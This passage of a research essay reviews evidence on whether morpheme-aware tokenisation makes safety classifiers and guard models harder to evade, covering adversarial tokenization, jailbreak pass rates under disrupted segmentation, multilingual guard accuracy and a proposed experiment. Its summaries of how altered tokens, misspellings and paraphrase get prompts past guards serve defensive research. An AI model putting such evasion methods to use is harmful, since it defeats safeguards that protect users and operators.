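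The drop of 29.8 points is probably larger than it would be for most tasks, because questions about letters inside words are unusually sensitive to tokenization. Steger and colleagues also tested a Llama model of eight billion parameters on more general questions, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no further training. Random tokenization lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 79.5% on a test of physical common sense and from 92.0% to 84.6% on a test of cause and effect. None of these tasks involved deciding whether a text is harmful.

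The closest evidence about safety comes from Geh and colleagues, whose 2025 work on "adversarial tokenization" both papers cite. They kept the text of requests unchanged and searched for ways of dividing it into tokens that led chat models to give unsafe answers. The models must have understood the requests well enough to answer them, but their training did not make them refuse. One explanation is that a model learns language from a vast and messy collection of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and tidier one, so its refusals depend more on the usual tokens. If so, unfamiliar divisions can open a recognition gap within a single model, between what it understands and what it has learnt to refuse. But this result concerns a model's own refusals, not a separate filter, and the method requires control over how the text is divided into tokens.

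### When the written text changes too

People who can only type have to change the text to change its tokens. Experiments that also change the text are more realistic but harder to interpret, because either the new tokens or the new characters may have caused the classifier to fail.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. It reports each guard's pass guardrail rate (PGR), the percentage of jailbreak prompts that the guard lets through. A low PGR is not always good, because a guard that blocks everything has a PGR of zero. One of the guards tested blocked almost every jailbreak prompt, but it also blocked every harmless one.

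One study tested guards that checked prompts before they reached a Llama 3 chat model. It first used six families of jailbreaks, then repeated the test after altering the prompts in a way that disrupts segmentation.

| Guard | PGR, original prompts | PGR, disrupted segmentation | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% | 1.44% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% | 6.50% |
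| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% | 1.92% |

Llama Guard let through 90.48% of the altered prompts, but it had already let through 70.05% of the originals, so the alteration accounts for about 20 points. Most of that increase comes from two families of automatically optimised prompts, where the PGR rose from 38% to 87% and from 47% to 95%. In another family, which spreads a request over several turns of a conversation, Llama Guard let nearly everything through both before and after the alteration.

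Disrupted segmentation did not have a consistent effect even on a single guard. SelfDefend's average stayed steady, but its PGR rose by about 16 points on a family of prompts in several languages and fell by about 14 and 12 points on two other families.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an attack got past both the guard and the chat model and produced a harmful answer. With Llama Guard in place, 9.20% of the original attacks did so, compared with 6.72% of the altered ones. One family accounts for the whole decrease; across the other five, the average rose slightly, from about 6.5% to 7.3%. The 20-point rise in the PGR greatly overstates the rise in successful evasion, because the chat model refused or failed to make sense of most of the extra prompts the guard let through.

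SelfGrader comes close to the imagined case in which filter and reader share the same tokens. By default, it uses the protected chat model itself as the guard, so the filter and the reader have the same tokeniser and training text. The model grades each prompt numerically for how malicious it is and again for how benign it is, and the software combines the probabilities the model assigns to the possible grades. Disrupted segmentation did not raise the average PGR.

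Sharing a model was not sufficient, however, because a filter can also miss harmful text for reasons unrelated to how it divides words. When Zhang and colleagues removed the example prompts and their scores from the grading instructions, the PGR on the original prompts rose from 2.51% to 70.27%, although the model and its tokens were the same. The model could presumably process the prompts as well as before, but it no longer had a clear standard for what to block.

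Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's decline to the disrupted tokens. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the alteration also changed the characters in the prompt, and they didn't test a change to the characters that left the tokens of the original words intact. They also designed SelfGrader, so they were comparing their own system with its rivals.

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that classifiers with Unigram tokenisers resisted one class of text alterations better than classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenisers. But each type of tokeniser was paired with different model families, so the tokeniser may not explain the difference.

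### Two tokenisers for one text

A filter and the model it protects may have different tokenisers, in which case they receive different units even from unaltered text. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) took 100 random token sequences from the vocabulary of one safety classifier, a DeBERTa model, and passed the same text through Llama Guard's tokeniser. The number of tokens grew by a factor of 1.73 on average, so a sequence of 20 became about 35. Random sequences are not normal sentences, and the factor for ordinary English could be quite different.

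In one test, 50 altered prompts got past the DeBERTa classifier, but none of them got past Llama Guard. Leong hypothesizes that the difference in tokens might be the reason, since a change that has a precise effect on one set of tokens has a less predictable effect on another. Leong did not test this, and the two classifiers also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could explain the result.

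If the hypothesis is correct, a mismatch between tokenisers can help a defender who uses two classifiers, even if neither tokeniser respects morphemes, because the same alteration is less likely to fool both. Like the other experiments with changed segmentation, Leong's did not measure morphological alignment, so it can't show whether a classifier whose tokens matched morphemes more closely would have been harder to fool.

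### Guard models in different languages

If mismatches between tokens and morphemes were a major cause of misses, guard models should do worst in languages with long, richly inflected words. Guard models often do better in English than in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African languages, reports that every family of models it examined scored highest in English. This fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers train and test these models mainly on English.

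*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers this explanation for why some guards do well in English and badly in other languages. In training, a guard learns a boundary between harmful and harmless text. If it was trained only on English, nothing has corrected that boundary for other languages, even if the underlying model understands them. This mismatch between training and use would arise even in a language whose tokens matched its morphemes perfectly.

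Upadhayay and Behzadan compared their own guard, X-Guard, with Llama Guard 3 in the eight languages Llama Guard officially supports. The figures are the percentages of test items each guard labelled correctly.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
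| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |

Outside English, the two guards' results put the languages in nearly opposite order. Llama Guard did best in French and worst in Hindi, and X-Guard did the reverse. French grammar is the same for both guards, so it can't be the main reason for both French results. The Thai results also count against an explanation based on inflection, because Llama Guard did worse in Thai, whose words have hardly any endings, than in Spanish, which has dozens of forms for each verb.

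X-Guard's scores depend partly on how well it translates the other languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan took a translation program that handled 49 languages and trained it to handle 132. On a standard 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, the program then scored 39.7 for languages it already handled and 19.1 for the new ones. Even after further training on all the languages, previous exposure to a language made a large difference.

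*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares Korean, Telugu and Swahili. All three are agglutinative, meaning they build words by stringing together morphemes that mostly have one function each, as Turkish does. The researchers checked how often two guard models agreed with human judges about answers to 50 harmful prompts in each language.

| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
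|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Korean and Swahili are both agglutinative, but they are at opposite ends of the table. Bengali, which is less agglutinative, scored about the same as Telugu. The researchers connect the low scores with a shortage of training data in languages such as Swahili. Their method may also have favoured Korean, because the human judges read all the answers in Korean translation. In the other languages, a guard and a judge could disagree because the translation had changed the meaning. The 70% score for Swahili is based on only 50 prompts, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points.

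*IndicGuard* (2026) reduces the imbalance by training a separate guard for each of 11 languages on the same kinds of data. When the guards classify users' prompts, their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) range only from 0.836 for Tamil to 0.864 for English. The four Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam), which are strongly agglutinative, average 0.841, compared with 0.844 for the six Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali.

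This is the best evidence here that guard models can handle richly inflected languages almost as well as others when they have suitable training data. It doesn't rule out an effect of morphology, because the models had probably been trained on different amounts of text in each language before their safety training, and a test of typical prompts may contain few of the rare forms that would be hardest to recognise.

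The same difficulty affects research on language models generally. In a 2025 paper, Arnett and Bergen asked why they perform worse for morphologically complex languages. According to Perros and colleagues, Arnett and Bergen compared agglutinative languages with fusional ones, where a single ending often combines several functions. For example, the "-o" in Spanish "hablo" ("I speak") marks person, number and tense. The difference in performance shrank most when Arnett and Bergen equalised the training data, allowing for how efficiently computers encode each language.

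In the most common encoding, a Greek letter takes up two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes up one. A gigabyte of Greek therefore contains only about half as many letters as a gigabyte of English, so a model trained on a gigabyte of each gets much less Greek text. Someone who overlooked this could blame Greek grammar for poor results caused by the shortage of text.

Comparisons between guard models are also hard to interpret. Developers often translate their safety data from English, so a low score may reflect poor translation. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that translation can lose expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety. It instead generates test prompts directly in the target languages, which include Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Arabic, and bases them on the rules of different jurisdictions. This makes the tests more realistic for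 each country. But the Turkish prompts differ from the English ones in content as well as grammar, so a difference in scores still would not isolate the effect of morphology.

A controlled test would compare guard models for one language, trained on the same text and differing only in their tokenisers, on common and rare forms of the same words. The Telugu experiments came close to this design but did not test safety.

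## Whether a morpheme-aware filter would be harder to evade

According to step 5 of the argument, a filter that identifies stems, affixes and clitics would recognise harmful text that other filters miss. This is plausible for ordinary word forms, as the Turkish forms of "kitap" showed. It is much less clear that such a filter would stop someone trying to evade it.

### From a written word to a decision

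A morpheme-aware filter normalises the text, lists the possible ways to divide each word, uses the context to choose one, and then decides whether to block the message. A Hebrew example shows why it needs all of these stages.

Suppose the dog forum opens a Hebrew section. Onions are poisonous to dogs, so the owner wants to block recipes that contain them. The Hebrew for "onion" is בצל (b-ts-l). Hebrew writers usually leave out most vowels, and they attach short words such as "and" and "in" to the front of the next word. "In" is b and "shade" is ts-l, so "in the shade" is spelled the same as "onion". Adding v ("and") to the front gives a word that can mean either "and an onion" or "and in the shade".

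| Written letters | Division | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b-ts-l | btsl | onion |
| b-ts-l | b\|tsl | in the shade |
| v-b-ts-l | v\|btsl | and onion |
| v-b-ts-l | v\|b\|tsl | and in the shade |

Here, a whole-word search for "onion" misses "carrot and onion" because "and" is attached to the word, and it wrongly blocks a message about a dog asleep in the shade.

Normalising means replacing different ways of writing the same thing with one standard form. Some Hebrew letters, for example, have a separate form for the end of a word, and computers store the two forms as different characters. *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final forms with the ordinary ones, so that "he is walking" and "they are walking" share all three letters of their root.

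The filter then looks up each word in a dictionary and a list of prefixes, and finds both divisions of v-b-ts-l. A program trained on annotated sentences estimates how likely each division is. After "carrot", the writer probably means "and onion", and after "in the sun", probably "and in the shade".

A short message may not contain enough context to show which meaning is intended. Suppose the program gives "onion" a probability of 30%. A filter that blocks every message that could mean "onion" will block many harmless remarks about shade. If it instead blocks only when "onion" is the most likely meaning, it will let this message through, along with some onion recipes.

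A morpheme-aware filter can make its final decision by comparing the stems with a list or by giving the morphemes to a trained classifier as tokens. Nearly all the relevant experiments test classifiers.

### How accurately programs divide Hebrew and Arabic words

Gazit and colleagues developed SPLINTER, a method for languages in which the letters of a root are not always adjacent. In the Hebrew for "to work", לעבוד, the second, third and fifth letters are the root, and the other two belong to a grammatical pattern. A BPE tokeniser with 2,000 tokens cut this word after the second letter, splitting the root. SPLINTER removes pattern letters one at a time, choosing letters whose removal usually leaves another real word, and records each letter with its position. BPE then runs on the rearranged text, in which the root letters are adjacent. For "to work", it produced one token for the root and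 one for the pattern.

The researchers trained a Hebrew language model on text rearranged in this way and compared it with DictaBERT, an existing model with the same training texts and settings. DictaBERT separated attached words such as "and" from the words after them with 99.1% accuracy. The new model reached 99.3%, which reduced errors by more than 20%.

Many of DictaBERT's errors involved rare combinations. Hebrew writers can attach several short words to the front of another word, in more than 100 combinations, and most of the longer combinations seldom occur before any particular word. DictaBERT often split off one letter too few, as in the single written word for "and that his students". In "and from bids" it split off too much, probably because "bids" begins with the letter that also means "the". The SPLINTER model divided both words correctly. A program that is right 99% of the time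 on ordinary text may therefore do much worse on unusual forms, which are also the forms a filter is most likely to miss.

On one question in a reading test, DictaBERT apparently failed to connect two forms of one word. The question was when the first excavations took place in part of Jerusalem. The sentence with the correct answer, 1911, contained the Hebrew for "his excavation", a single written word that differs from "excavations" in the middle as well as at the end. DictaBERT answered 1923, from a sentence with the exact word "excavations", while the SPLINTER model answered 1911. Gazit and colleagues attribute this to the new tokens. The SPLINTER model also scored higher on the whole test (74.4 against 72.9), but the two models tied on analysing the grammar of sentences.

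Arabic writers also attach conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns to neighbouring words. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tested whether four general language models could separate every clitic except the definite article in raw Standard Arabic text. The models did this once with only instructions and once with ten solved examples that resembled the sentence. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

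| Model | Instructions only | With ten similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 | 51.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7 | 98.2 |

CAMeL Tools, a program built for Arabic, scored 98.0. GPT-5.2 did about as well when given examples, and stronger models have come out since. But the examples came from a large collection of sentences that linguists had already annotated, so this method still needs expert work. Gemini was also 1,000 to 8,000 times slower than the dedicated programs and cost over $200 to run on the test sets, which contain about 90,000 words in total. That would be impractical for a filter that has to check every message.

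Adel and colleagues examined the errors in 500 sentences by hand. More than half of Gemini's errors were pieces that did not occur in the text, including the English words "village" and "standard". A filter that relied on such an analysis could block a message over a word it didn't contain, though the filter's operator could prevent many of these errors by checking each piece against the original. More than half of the CAMeL Tools errors concerned punctuation, such as a Western question mark in place of an Arabic one. Only 11% of its errors were words it had not divided enough, which is the kind of error that would matter most for a filter.

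These results are for Standard Arabic, mostly from edited texts. Arabic speakers often write online in their own dialects, which the study did not cover, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a program would divide the words in a forum post.

### Hate speech in Turkish and Korean

Researchers have directly tested how the choice of units affects hate speech detection, at least in Turkish and Korean. In *Impact of Tokenization on Language Models*, Toraman, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022) trained five Turkish language models of the same design, each with a different tokeniser, then trained each further to label tweets as hateful, offensive or normal, using a collection of 100,000. Some tokenisers had no token for certain words or stems and replaced them all with a single "unknown" token.

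| Unit | F1 score | Unknown tokens in the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.745 | almost none |
| BPE | 0.738 | none |
| Morphemes | 0.726 | 17.1% |
| Whole words | 0.648 | 51.5% |
| Characters | 0.607 | not reported |

Morphemes did far better than whole words, as expected from step 5, but slightly worse than the two ordinary methods. The difference from WordPiece was statistically significant.

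The unknown tokens may explain it. The morpheme tokeniser never cut a stem into smaller pieces, so the model received the same "unknown" token for every stem outside its vocabulary. The model therefore could not distinguish a rare insult from the name of a village. In the tweets, 17.1% of the morpheme tokens were unknown, compared with 2.1% in news articles. The program that found the morphemes also made mistakes, such as leaving "İstanbullular" ("people of Istanbul") whole, although the word consists of the city's name and two endings.

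Korean gives a more favourable result. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and one block can contain parts of two morphemes. The block for "will go", for instance, contains both the verb and the future ending. *Improving Korean NLP Tasks with Linguistically Informed Subword Tokenization and Sub-character Decomposition* (Jeon, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares plain WordPiece with methods that first divide a text into morphemes. One of these methods also splits the blocks into letters before applying WordPiece. The table gives F1 scores for hate speech detection, again out of 100, with two vocabulary sizes.

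| Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 64.82 | 61.98 |
| Letters, then WordPiece | 64.09 | 62.20 |
| Morphemes, then WordPiece | 65.81 | 66.07 |
| Morphemes, then letters, then WordPiece | 66.67 | 68.55 |

Splitting the text into morphemes raised the scores with both vocabularies. With the smaller one, the gain was only one or two points, which is small given that doubling the vocabulary lowered plain WordPiece's score by nearly three. With the larger one, the gain was four to six and a half points. Jeon and colleagues measured these scores on the same messages they used to choose their training settings, so all the scores may be a little too high.

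The Turkish and Korean results probably differ because the tokenisers handled unfamiliar words differently. In the Korean experiments, WordPiece could divide an unfamiliar stem into smaller pieces, and less than 1% of tokens were unknown. The Turkish morpheme tokeniser had no such fallback. The languages, data and vocabulary sizes also differed, so the explanation is uncertain. There seem to be no comparable tests on abusive language in Arabic, Hebrew or Finnish.

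*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026), a much larger Turkish study, compares characters, whole words and morphemes on several tasks, but none of them is hate speech detection or any other safety task. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies I* (2026), a blog post about the study, Altinok reports that morphemes gave the best results overall. On sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings was about 0.45 for morphemes, 0.25 for whole words and 0.12 for characters.

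However, models that classified film reviews as positive or negative scored 84.3% using characters and about 85% using whole words. Reviewers rely on a small set of strong words such as "berbat" ("awful"), and once the vocabulary contained them, adding rarer words did not help. A filter for messages full of well-known insults might also gain little from using morphemes.

On these tasks, the character model differed in design from the other two and had no pretrained vectors, so its low similarity score may have little to do with its use of characters.

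### Word forms that no list contains

The best argument for morphemes is that a program with a list of stems and endings can recognise new combinations of them. Altinok's blog post illustrates this with the verbs "gitmek" ("to go"), "gelmek" ("to come") and "bitmek" ("to end"). Each appears in four forms, such as "gitmedim" ("I did not go"), which divides into git|me|di|m. Covering these forms takes 12 entries in a vocabulary of whole words but only eight in a vocabulary of morphemes (three stems and five endings). A fourth verb of the same type would add four entries to the list of words but only one to the list of morphemes. Verbs in actual use have far more than four forms, so the real saving is much greater.

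For a classifier, it also helps if related forms have related representations. Şakar (2026), in *Morpheus*, trained a model to predict morpheme boundaries in Turkish words. The model divided 70% of rare roots exactly as a reference list did, compared with at most 45% for the ordinary tokenisers. It also produces a vector for each word, and words with the same root tend to have similar vectors. These vectors scored 0.89 out of 1 at finding words from the same family, while a large general-purpose model scored 0.72.

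Such vectors would suit a filter that has to connect "kitabımız" ("our book") with "kitap" ("book"). They contain almost no information about grammatical case, but a filter that looks only for the stem does not need it. However, vectors that group all words with the same root may also place "bookseller" close to "book", so the filter might block both.

None of this shows that correct morphemes are what helps, because a morpheme tokeniser usually also cuts words into more pieces. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, separated the two effects in Amharic, an Ethiopian language whose roots, like those of Hebrew, are sets of consonants. They gave one model a token for the root of each word, so that "he broke" and "it was broken" shared a token. For a second model, they kept the number of tokens in each word the same but scrambled the roots, so that related forms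 shared a root token only by chance.

The models had to find names and dates in news articles. Models given real roots scored 4.86 points higher than models given scrambled ones in one set of experiments, and 4.65 points higher in another that used new software and a different list of roots. Since the scrambled version had as many tokens, the gain must come from grouping the forms of each root. Antall and Saha suggest that a shared root token lets a model learn from all the forms together, including those that occur only once or twice in the training text.

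This is good evidence that morphemes can help a classifier on a task that isn't about grammar. But the models had no more than about two million parameters and learned the task from 1,750 sentences. A guard model already trained on a lot of Amharic may have learned that the forms belong together without help from its tokeniser.

### Misspelt words, double meanings and paraphrase

A program that finds morphemes relies on correct spelling, which online writing often lacks. In *Morpheme Matters*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared three Korean tokenisers: plain BPE, BPE that couldn't cross morpheme boundaries, and a version of the second that also restored each morpheme to its dictionary form. Restoring the dictionary forms raised the score on a reading test from 66.35 to 69.33, but accuracy on film comments fell slightly, from 86.07% to 85.73%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to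 typing errors, abbreviations and new words, which the program that finds morphemes often analysed incorrectly.

Both morpheme methods still beat plain BPE, which scored 85.04% on the comments, so ordinary bad spelling did not cancel the whole benefit. Deliberate misspellings could do more damage, because someone who wants to evade the filter can keep trying until one works.

Words with several possible divisions cause the opposite error. Jeon and colleagues discuss a Korean sentence that means "If I had been you, I would have eaten seafood ramen". The letters for "ramen" occur twice, first as an ending that means "if" and then as the noodle dish. A filter against noodles that confused the two would block many harmless messages. Plain WordPiece also wrongly split the first word of the sentence, cutting off an unrelated piece that means "country".

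Better analysis can reduce both problems, but it cannot help when the stem is absent. When the forum member writes "felines" instead of "cats", the word is spelt correctly and the filter may divide it correctly too. If the owner added "feline" to the list of stems, the member could write about "pets that purr" instead. A filter has to interpret all three words together to recognise that phrase, and dividing "pets" into "pet" and "-s" contributes almost nothing.

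Using morphemes therefore probably helps most when a stem list replaces a word list, especially in languages such as Turkish. It helps a trained classifier less, because the classifier can learn many of the same connections from data. Neither change does much to stop someone who can choose other words.

### Other ways to repair a filter

An operator can make a filter less dependent on word boundaries without identifying morphemes. Each method solves a different problem and has its own drawbacks.

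| Method | What it repairs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading characters or bytes | Unknown words, and large changes in tokens after small changes in spelling | Longer inputs and slower decisions |
| Learning where to divide the text | Boundaries that a separate tokeniser fixed in advance | Heavy computation, or boundaries that ignore morphemes |
| Training on varied divisions | Errors on familiar words with unfamiliar tokens | Extra training |
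| Normalising the text | Different characters or spellings for the same word | Lost distinctions, and so more false alarms |
| Using the protected model's own representations | Text that the model understands but a separate filter does not | Access to the model, and new training when it changes |

Reading text as characters or bytes limits the effect of spelling mistakes. *TokSuite* gives the example of "doctor", which GPT-2's tokeniser keeps as one token. If a writer swaps the last two letters, the tokeniser splits the result into doct|ro, which shares no token with the original. ByT5, a model that reads bytes, receives the same six letters in a slightly different order. ByT5 may still not recognise the word, but its input stays closer to the original.

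Models that read characters or bytes have to process longer inputs. Six letters become six units instead of one, and letters in non-Latin scripts often take two or three bytes each. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) notes that such models work robustly across many languages but need more computing power and respond more slowly.

Character models may also be worse at capturing meaning. *Breaking Character* (2022) compared a character model with models that use ordinary tokens in several morphologically rich languages. The character model was about as good at labelling nouns and verbs but clearly worse at finding names and answering questions. Recognising harmful text is probably more like answering questions than labelling nouns. Characters performed worst in the Turkish hate speech test, although Toraman and colleagues suspect that their model was too small to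 make good use of them.

Some language models learn where to divide text while they learn to predict it. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, tested two such designs in 18 languages. One considers all possible divisions of each word and learns which are most useful. Early in training it divided "reaping" as rea|ping, and later as reap|ing. Its boundaries matched morphemes fairly well in some languages, such as Hindi (F1 about 0.65), but poorly in Telugu (about 0.26). In Tamil, the model divided one word correctly at first but later divided it incorrectly.

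This design requires too much computation for large models. The other, H-Net, is more practical, but its boundaries hardly match morphemes, with scores below 0.1 in every language. A model that learns its own units does not necessarily split text into morphemes, even in languages where they are plentiful.

Training on varied divisions doesn't change the tokeniser. The experiments with randomly divided text showed that it can make a model almost unaffected by where the boundaries fall. It takes relatively little compute and doesn't need a dictionary or a linguist. But it teaches the model only that different divisions of the same spelling are equivalent, not that "kitabım" and "kitap" are related or what to do with a misspelling.

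Normalisation handles some cases that varied training leaves out. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital. Many programs lowercase the dotted capital in "KİTAP" to two characters, an i and a separate dot, so a search for "kitap" fails. A program that applies the Turkish rule for capitals handles the word correctly.

Too much normalisation causes false alarms. A Spanish filter that removes all accents and other marks turns "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), so it could block any message that mentions a year. The operator can reduce this risk by giving a classifier both the original and the normalised text.

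A filter that uses the protected model's representations, as a probe does, is the most direct way to close a gap in understanding between the filter and the model. But its developers need access to the model's internal states, which an outside vendor may not have.

A single filter could normalise capitals, train on varied divisions and use a probe, all without a list of morphemes. An operator would have good reason to build a morpheme-aware filter only if it beat that combination, not just a word list.

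### An experiment that would decide

A controlled test of step 5 needs classifiers that differ only in how they divide words. Turkish would be a good language for the test because it has long words, programs that find morphemes and a large collection of labelled tweets. Comparing five versions of the classifier would separate the possible causes.

| Version | Units | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
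| BPE | Frequent strings | The usual choice |
| Fine BPE | Frequent strings, with as many tokens per word as the morpheme version | Tests whether smaller pieces are enough |
| Morphemes | Stems, affixes and clitics, with smaller pieces for unknown stems | The proposal in step 5 |
| Scrambled morphemes | The same number of tokens, with stems exchanged at random | Tests whether it matters that related forms share a stem |
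| Characters | Single letters | Needs no dictionary or word boundaries |

Comparing morphemes only with BPE could be misleading. In the second set of Amharic experiments, real roots scored 4.65 points above scrambled roots, but scrambled roots scored 3.39 points below BPE. Real roots therefore scored only 1.25 points above BPE, a difference that could have been chance. Without the scrambled version, Antall and Saha would have concluded that roots made no clear difference.

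Small differences in preparing the text can also distort the result. In the first version of his paper, Şakar reported that Morpheus predicted text better than the other tokenisers that preserve every character. He later found that a preparation step had removed the punctuation from the Morpheus text. With the punctuation restored, Morpheus did slightly worse than byte-level BPE and needed 30% more tokens.

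Chance also affects the scores. Antall and Saha trained each model five times from different random starting points. With real roots, one run scored 29.4 and the other four scored between 21.3 and 23.7. A study with a single run could have reported any of these scores, so the filter experiment should also include at least five runs of each version.

The classifiers would then need two separate tests. One would contain harmful messages in correct Turkish, using both common word forms and forms that never occurred in the safety training. The other would contain messages that testers had changed on purpose. A classifier could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

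For the second test, the testers should have the same number of attempts against each version and see whether each attempt succeeded. If they wrote all the messages to evade the BPE version and then reused them, the other versions would seem harder to evade than they are, because nobody would have looked for their weaknesses.

Each test also needs harmless messages with the same kinds of word forms and misspellings. Otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score on the altered messages by blocking every message that contains a spelling mistake.

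For a fair comparison, the researchers should set each version's threshold so that it blocks the same share of harmless messages, say 1%, and then compare how many harmful messages each version misses. Otherwise, one version may miss fewer only because it blocks more readily. The F1 scores from the Turkish and Korean studies do not allow this comparison, because they combine misses and false alarms into one number.

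The tests would have to be fairly large. If two versions each miss about 20% of harmful messages, the margin of error for the difference between them, with n messages for each, is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n).

With 1,000 messages, this is 3.5 percentage points, larger than the gap between morphemes and WordPiece in the Turkish study. With about 3,000, it falls to 2 points. Testing both versions on the same messages would usually reduce the number needed.

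Finally, the researchers must check that readers still understand the altered messages. They could ask Turkish speakers, and the language model behind the filter, to restate each one in plain words. If a version of the filter lets through 40 of 100 altered messages but readers understand only 25 of those, only those 25 count as evasions. The researchers should count evasions separately for people and for the model.

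If the morpheme version missed fewer unseen word forms than both fine BPE and scrambled morphemes, shared stems would be the likely reason, and step 5 would hold for ordinary language. For step 5 to hold for deliberate evasion, the morpheme version would also have to let through fewer of the altered messages that readers understood, after the testers had used all their attempts against it.
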